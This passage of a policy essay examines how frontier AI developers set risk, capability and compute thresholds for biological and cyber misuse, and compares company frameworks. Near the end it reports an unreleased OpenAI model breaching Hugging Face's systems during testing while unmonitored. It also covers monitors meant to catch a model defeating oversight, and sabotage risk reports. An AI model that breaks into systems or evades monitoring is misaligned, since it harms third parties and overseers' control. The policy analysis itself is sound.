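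Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that definitions like theirs are too narrow. Some skills are unconscious, so the expert can't describe them, and others belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up. She cites a Soviet biological weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory had detailed instructions and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff needed the original designers to work beside them, then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions. She adds that beginners can't spot the errors in a model's advice, and that producing a biological agent is only one stage in making a weapon.

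Each side's best example has limits. Breivik worked with explosives, and he is known because he succeeded, while nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. If the internet was enough for him without AI, the baseline is higher than many assume, which increases the total danger but leaves less for a model to add. The Soviet factory was producing a weapon for a state, which is harder than a small attack, and its staff had no adviser to answer questions at every step. The dialogues show that models can describe the work accurately, but they don't show that a beginner could do it. An earlier RAND study found no significant improvement in attack planning with a model's help, though *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that the RAND study used different methods and measured different outcomes.

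The dispute is therefore largely about how much a good adviser improves a beginner's chances of completing the laboratory steps. Trials in which people do the laboratory work can partly test this. Until they settle the question, developers shouldn't dismiss every other finding because beginners lack tacit knowledge, and critics shouldn't take accurate instructions as proof of uplift.

### The drifting baseline

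Every measure of uplift depends on what the attacker would use instead of the model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date and the company's own previous model. Even a well-chosen baseline is hard to quantify in biology. Cybersecurity analysts can check their estimates against breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts must estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would have done. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data complicate measurement.

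The strict view is that a developer should answer only for the risk its own release adds. This view draws on the concept of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extra risk from open-weight models beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. In the paper's six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

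Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies often showed that a model could do something harmful without showing that the harm was new. This criticism remains the best argument against triggers based on alarming answers alone. However, some of their conclusions are out of date. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low. Two years later Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding such flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models improved.

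The larger difficulty is that the baseline rises as better models are released. Suppose an attacker using search engines has a 1% chance of success, and a regulator requires a safety case for any model that adds at least one percentage point to the chance with the best tool already available. Five developers then release open-weight models, each adding 0.4 points to what the best earlier one offered. None of them reaches the trigger, but the attacker's chance has risen to 3%. If the regulator had kept search engines as the baseline, the third release would have required a safety case, because it brought the total increase to 1.2 points. A sixth model that equals the fifth has an uplift of two points measured against search engines and zero measured against the best open-weight model.

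*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI's framework compares its models with the tools of 2021. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deployment by citing its marginal risk relative to competitors.

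Reflection AI, for example, compared Beam with other open-weight models and called its contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Part of the evidence was the planning exercise described above, in which ten more people used an existing open-weight model, Kimi K3. Eight of those ten also scored zero, and the average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. One person accounted for most of the difference, which Reflection AI acknowledges is not statistically significant. It nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. No group worked without a model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift over search engines, although the low scores suggest that beginners made little progress in five hours with either model.

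Defenders of the strict view reasonably reply that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents no attack and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But this holds only if the models are interchangeable. A new one may be cheaper to run, easier to use or better at a step where the old one fails. GovAI also points out that some risks, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users regardless of what competitors do.

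Marginal reasoning can also obscure responsibility when several developers create the same danger. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes three hypothetical developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if any one of them stopped. Each could therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours measuring the increase in risk for dangers that already exist, but it warns of a similar problem in which each company may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

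A legal trigger would work better with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before capable chatbots. The developer could still argue in its safety case that equally capable models are already public, but would have to do so openly and also state the total uplift. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes, and eventually almost every new model might exceed it. If that happens, regulators could shorten the safety case for models that add nothing new, while keeping the old baseline so the total uplift remains visible.

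## Kinds of threshold and how they are derived

With a fixed baseline, testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker. Someone still has to decide how much help is too much and set that limit as a threshold that a developer can check.

### Four kinds of threshold

A training compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory task. A risk threshold is a maximum probability of a stated harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A severity threshold specifies only the outcome, such as 1,000 deaths from one attack, and covers any model that could contribute to it.

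| Threshold | What it measures | When it can be known | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations performed in training | Before training starts | Misses efficient models and catches harmless large ones |
| Capability | What the model can do | Once there is a model to test | Ignores the number of attackers and the strength of defences; weak tests miss abilities |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Only as an estimate | Estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and developers gain from low ones |
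| Severity of outcome | Size of the harm in a described scenario | The limit is clear in advance, the actual harm only afterwards | Treats likely and unlikely events alike; misses scenarios nobody described |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fastest. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could cut the training needed for some abilities from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. It also finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it reviews attaches a duty to compute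 used after training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, or give an existing model new skills with less than 1% of the original compute. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Compute thresholds also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice assumed that its duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Lowering the threshold to cover efficient models would add still more. Compute is therefore most useful for choosing which models to test.

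A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but a test of the model doesn't measure conditions outside it. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible, and often leave out factors such as who the attackers are. For example, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous if most organisations start repairing flaws within hours, but its test score stays the same.

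Severity thresholds, such as the figures for deaths and damage in statutes, help define which harms count. They make poor triggers on their own because almost any general-purpose tool could contribute to a disaster in some scenario. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more usable version, the outcome-based threshold, in which testers check how much a model would help someone carry out a specific scenario. The Forum cautions that realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write.

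### Using risk to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes using compute to identify the models that need scrutiny and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds would help to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

To derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, a regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

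Without these steps, nobody can say how much danger a capability threshold permits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework only 20% for defining its risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm but doesn't explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition.

Koessler and colleagues first argue that risk thresholds limit harm to society directly, while compute and capability are only proxies for it. Companies would then be more likely to go ahead only when the risk is acceptable to society. Expressing cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, would also let a regulator be equally strict about both. Setting the limit in advance would make it harder for a company to decide, after testing, that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The EU Code applies part of this idea. According to CSET, a policy research centre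 at Georgetown University, it requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance but lets them choose how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose, since the public bears the harm.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless oppose basing decisions on risk estimates alone. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A strict rule would give a company eager to release a model a reason to lower its estimates by picking the most favourable assumptions. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want them weighed alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design.

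Under their proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the capability has large benefits or the estimate seems unreliable. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that the risk threshold was meant to remove. A legal version should at least require the company to publish the estimate and its reasons for departing from it.

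Other industries have no agreed figure for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even 1 in a billion is unacceptable.

### A worked derivation

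Suppose a government will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model leads to a mass-casualty event, and analysts expect five serious attempts a year. These numbers are invented.

Permitted rise in success per attempt = tolerated yearly chance ÷ attempts per year

The result is 0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse the model, and the people stopped get no help from it. Only one attempt in 100 then benefits from the model, so the permitted rise for that attempt is 100 times larger, or 0.2 percentage points.

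The next table shows how this answer changes when one input is wrong by a factor of ten. For safeguards, the factor applies to the share of attempts that get through.

| Input | Stricter or worse case | Permitted rise | Looser or better case | Permitted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated chance of 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 points | 1 in 1,000 | 2 points |
| 5 attempts a year | 50 | 0.02 points | 0.5 | 2 points |
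| Safeguards stop 99% | 90% | 0.02 points | 99.9% | 2 points |

Errors in the same direction multiply. If there are really 50 attempts a year and safeguards stop only 90% of them, a model at the 0.2-point threshold adds a yearly risk of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The safeguards figure deserves particular suspicion, because a drop from 99% to 90% looks small but lets through ten times as many attempts.

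A regulator can't use 0.2 percentage points directly as a capability threshold, because a trial would need thousands of participants to detect such a small change. Testers can instead measure success on a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. Analysts then estimate how often someone who can do the proxy task would complete the rest of the attack. If that chance is 2%, a 10-point rise in success on the proxy task corresponds to a 0.2-point rise for the whole attack, so the capability threshold is 10 points. If the true chance is 20%, the threshold should be 1 point. If it is 0.2%, the threshold would be 100 points, which a model could reach only by raising success on the proxy task from 0% to 100%.

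The regulator must also say whether the tolerated risk applies to one model or to all of them. If ten developers each reach a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, they once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000.

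Righetti worked in the opposite direction, from a capability threshold to a yearly risk. His threshold requires a randomised trial to find that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and an expert panel to judge that AI also helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. He estimated that crossing it would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase of 85 times the tolerance in the invented example. The reviewers' median estimates, 0.1% and 0.6%, give an increase of 50 times the tolerance, so a regulator would reach the same decision with either set of figures.

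Righetti's estimates assume no new safeguards. If safeguards stopped 99% of the added risk, his increase would fall just below the invented tolerance, so meeting it would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards really were that effective. The starting risk of 0.15% is 15 times the tolerance, so every model, even a harmless one, would fail a limit on total risk. The limit therefore has to apply to the increase.

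### Whether the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack or how often safeguards will stop them, and most of the numbers used rest on expert judgement. Critics can therefore object that the arithmetic merely makes guesses look scientific.

But a qualitative threshold relies on the same guesses without stating them. A developer that promises to act when its model "significantly" helps attackers has judged how much help is tolerable, which depends on how many attackers there are and how much harm they could do. Two people can agree on the word while one means a rise of 1 percentage point and the other means 20. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many company thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "material" without defining them.

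*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. A prediction that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold is much easier to test than a prediction of "significant" damage, because analysts know they must revise their model if the yearly figures don't move.

This reply works well for common cyberattacks but poorly for rare catastrophes. After a century without a mass-casualty attack, analysts could barely tell whether the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. They can still check parts of the calculation, such as how often safeguards stop professional testers. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value, and combine the ranges in simulations. That reduces the false precision the critics object to, but it can't make the underlying judgements correct.

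### Bayesian networks and phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a more systematic way to combine such judgements with data. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. Arrows show which variables influence others. When analysts get new evidence about one variable, they recalculate the probabilities of the rest.

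Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or infect computers. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Other variables include how well the AI writes and how well the email filter works. The evidence they collected includes an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms.

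One industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. These counts alone don't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues drew an illustrative network but did not calculate a risk from it. As a hypothetical example of such a calculation, suppose a filter lets through 10% of phishing emails, and employees open half of the convincing ones they receive and a tenth of the others.

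| Situation | Convincing emails | Emails that pass the filter | Chance that an employee opens a given email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Attackers use AI | 60% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Defenders also use AI | 60% | 3% | 1.0% |

A test of the model's writing would give the same result in the second and third situations, even though the danger in the third is lower than before AI. The calculation assumes that the filter catches convincing and clumsy emails equally well. If it doesn't, the network needs another arrow, from how convincing an email is to whether the filter catches it.

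Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities used in a network. Security companies supply much of the data and may exaggerate threats that their products address. Analysts would also have to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods. The phishing case therefore demonstrates how to organise evidence but has not produced a threshold that a law could use.

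They also criticise developers for treating thresholds as yes-or-no lines when risk is a matter of degree. But a legal duty either applies or doesn't, so a regulator would still have to draw a line, though a network could help it decide where.

### What developers agree on in biology

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It found variations on one core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do.

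The Forum also reports a preliminary consensus that a single test is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Developers should combine evidence about several abilities, including help with acquiring materials, help with design, and biological research the model does by itself. The Forum leaves open how much evidence is enough and how test results translate into risk. It says crossing the threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards.

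That role suits a safety case trigger, since crossing the threshold would require the developer to argue that the model is safe but would not ban it. The companies still agree less than they appear to, because those that use the same wording without agreeing on what probability to tolerate could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

### Margins, early warnings and doubt

A safety margin is the gap between the level at which analysts think the risk becomes unacceptable and the lower level at which the developer must act. In the worked example, a regulator worried about a tenfold error in one input could set the capability threshold at 1 percentage point instead of 10. Guarding against tenfold errors in two inputs would lower the threshold to 0.1 percentage points, a difference too small for an ordinary trial to detect.

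Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms. The Dutch nuclear industry, for example, makes its limit a hundred times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths.

An early-warning level is a test result, set below the threshold itself, at which a developer should start preparing. A high score on a cheap automated test might require the developer to begin a full human trial and start building safeguards, both of which can take months. Under the EU Code, developers run quick tests at points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. They also estimate when they will reach the next risk tier.

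Even a full trial may leave doubt about whether a threshold has been reached. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points, and a trial finds a rise of 6 with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 13. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the interval includes rises above it. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, the developer must treat the threshold as reached. It could then run a larger trial, which might narrow the interval enough to exclude 10.

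This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as Cullen's reform did with offshore operators. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

Such a rule needs a stated level of confidence, because nobody can rule anything out with certainty. It also needs standards for the tests. If the proxy task is so hard that everyone fails with or without the model, the interval will be narrow and close to zero, and the developer will seem to have ruled out a danger that it never properly tested for.

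The highest biological thresholds are also difficult to test because they describe a complete achievement, such as developing a novel weapon, which no developer could ethically test from start to finish. A developer can therefore always point to an untested step and conclude that its model falls short. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic still added protections against both, but a less cautious company could have reached the same conclusion and added none against novel weapons.

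One proposal would keep the highest thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would concern one bottleneck and depend on results that a developer can collect, such as the time participants save in a trial or how often experts must correct the model's work. The developer would commit in advance to particular protections at each level. It would then have to act on partial evidence or justify not acting.

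Intermediate levels would produce more false alarms, because easing one bottleneck adds little danger if another still stops the attacker. The burden of a false alarm could be modest if an intermediate level required only further tests and a short safety case, with the full safety case required only at the red line.

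## The thresholds that AI developers have set

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a form of intermediate level to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). This "tracked capability level" covers CBRN help that could lead to significant harm, and is below the "critical capability level" for severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also have two levels each for biology and chemistry, but they set different thresholds and attach different duties to them.

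### Wording and consequences

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates known weapons from novel ones. Anthropic's reports on individual models call the level for known weapons CB-1 and the level for novel weapons CB-2.

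| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Give meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Misuse safeguards before release, and security controls |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts, or nobody | None stated | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
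| OpenAI, cyber, High | None stated | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Misuse safeguards before release, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and security controls |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | None stated | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
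| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Significantly help them obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep present safeguards or better ones |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend present safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers |
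| Google DeepMind, CBRN, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Safeguards and an assessment of residual risk |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Add expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, critical | None stated | No generative AI | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case |

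Anthropic has no row for cyber because its policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026, three months after the Mythos Preview tests.

The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model helped chemistry students make a known chemical weapon able to kill about 30 people. It would seem to meet OpenAI's High threshold, which requires only that novices could create a known threat, although the attack would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It would probably not meet Anthropic's CB-1, because 30 deaths is hardly "catastrophic" in Anthropic's sense. Under Google DeepMind's framework, it might reach the tracked level or neither level. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm.

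Anthropic describes its threat actors most fully. The team in CB-2 has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would replace specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide. Google DeepMind specifies its actors' resources but not their skills. For cyberattacks, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind says who the attacker is, so a tester has to decide whether to measure how much the model helps a beginner or a professional.

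### Safety case or safeguards

Among these three companies, only Google DeepMind explicitly requires a safety case before release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels. An internal body must accept it before the company offers the model to outsiders. The company may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers, if the same body finds the remaining risk acceptable. A model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks doesn't need a safety case for internal use.

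Google DeepMind may still justify a release by its low marginal risk relative to competitors. The GovAI researcher also criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report when a model reaches its High capability threshold. The report must identify how severe harm could happen, match each route to particular safeguards, give evidence that these work, estimate the remaining risk and state any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and senior management decides. The report is close to a safety case. However, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the framework says almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much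 of a commitment".

Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make something like a safety case at the CB-1 threshold. This would be "a strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Anthropic makes no such prediction for CB-2, where it recommends security at roughly level 4 of RAND's five-level scale, enough to resist most operations by the most capable states. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for CB-1 to a wider range of requests. Anthropic therefore thinks its planned response to novel weapons may be less than the danger calls for.

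Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it is meeting the recommended standard, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Readers can therefore see much of the argument that a safety case would contain. But the chief executive and one other officer usually decide whether the argument is good enough. The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances until it can make a strong argument, but only for models that can automate AI research, so crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger that commitment.

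### The older Anthropic levels and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Before February 2026, Anthropic's levels were called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 was for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds acquire any of the four kinds of weapon. It required the ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft that includes filters on dangerous requests. CBRN-4 was for models that could help state weapons programmes, and it required stronger protections.

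Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds when it changed CBRN to CB. OpenAI had already moved both to its research list. If a model showed such capabilities, OpenAI might strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, but its framework has no nuclear level that triggers a report. Meta's 2025 framework never included these weapons. Google DeepMind still covers them, but it uses one threshold for all four kinds of weapon, so testers can't tell from the wording what nuclear help would count. Company thresholds would therefore give a law little basis for a nuclear trigger.

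### Meta, xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* describes catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and rates models by how much they would help someone cause one. A model is High if it would help significantly, and Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to cause the outcome. Meta would not release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a Critical one. The Critical threshold is hard to meet because of the word "uniquely": a model that made an attack much easier might still not be the only way to carry it out.

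xAI's August 2025 framework set a number. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests in a set of restricted questions. This measures how reliably the model refuses, so a very capable model and a weak one could get the same score. The figure is useful evidence for a safeguards argument, but it can't show when a developer needs to make one.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 that sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line can go into ordinary use. Those between the lines need stronger protections and controlled release, and crossing a red line should stop development or deployment. METR compared twelve other policies and found that eight, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting development.

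### What happened when models reached the levels

In the first major tests of these policies, in 2025, each company acted before it had proof that its model was dangerous. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. It had not established that the model reached CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It did rule out that the model needed the next standard up. Acting early also let Anthropic improve the new protections in use while it continued testing.

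OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also released in 2025, passed the alert threshold for the cyber critical capability level without reaching the level itself. An alert means that a model might reach the level before the company's next full assessment. The company must then examine how close the model is and prepare a response, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. Under the 2026 framework, the company may respond by raising the alert threshold if it judges that its models are still far from the critical level. This is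 reasonable if the old test was too easy, but it also lets the company end an alert on its own judgment.

These cases show that thresholds can change what companies do, at least when a company already has safeguards ready, but that much depends on its willingness to treat doubt as a reason to act. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was warning that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In response, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

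### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that its own framework required against misalignment, meaning harmful model behaviour that nobody asked for.

The dispute was about two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High cyber model on a large scale internally, with no further condition. According to the risks column, such a model could defeat OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were therefore necessary only for a model with both abilities,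 and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It also called its own wording ambiguous.

The critics' reading fits the text better. Another table, on long-range autonomy, suggests a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any category that OpenAI tracks closely, though it lists only "potential" responses, which leaves OpenAI some discretion. On OpenAI's reading, the duty to produce a report also depended on a finding of long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no agreed test because its framework treats the ability as a research subject.

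OpenAI had made the cyber finding, and the dispute was only about what that finding required the company to do. A law that uses company thresholds would therefore need to list the resulting duties in one place, and someone other than the developer would have to decide what any unclear wording means.

### Claude Mythos and the two CB levels

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately for the two kinds of biological and chemical risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. It could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't reach CB-2, and later drew the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.

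Anthropic then changed CB-2 on 26 May. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reports that the older wording centred on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development and deployment of a novel weapon. Anthropic said the new wording would better track the danger it had in mind.

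The new test is clearer but probably harder to meet. A model that cut a capable team's work from five years to two would arguably have given the team significant help, but it would not meet the new test if the team still had to recruit the specialist. The finding on Mythos Preview came before the change, so the new wording can't explain it. For later models, "below CB-2" may mean something different from what it meant in April.

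### Why OpenAI is rewriting its framework

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework offered little guidance on what to do next. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not yet specify what those safeguards were.

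In the other event, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework's misuse safeguards at High, which apply before release, would not have covered this danger because the model caused harm in a test, without a malicious customer.

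OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels envisaged in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. It said the new measures were not only a reaction to the breach. OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on models it was preparing for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

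Constantin describes the most concrete new measure, automated monitors that check every piece of text the model processes and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made them compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

OpenAI's 2025 framework said that the company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level, which is the highest. *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and still cited the 2025 framework. The model therefore reached Critical before OpenAI had finished its rules for that level, though the same announcement described stronger safeguards. A new framework does not appear to have come out by early December, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

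OpenAI has moved towards a broader duty. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is working on a framework for these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a process that includes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use or release.

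Under this approach, the duty would start with training rather than with a dangerous test result. This would remove one weakness of capability triggers, that a model can do damage before anyone has finished measuring its capabilities. A requirement that covers every frontier training run also doesn't depend on how the High and Critical thresholds are worded, although the safety case would still need some standard for acceptable risk.

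### Outside scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that criticised OpenAI's definition of its risk tolerance, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or clearly specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting is higher because a policy can promise to halt without saying exactly when.

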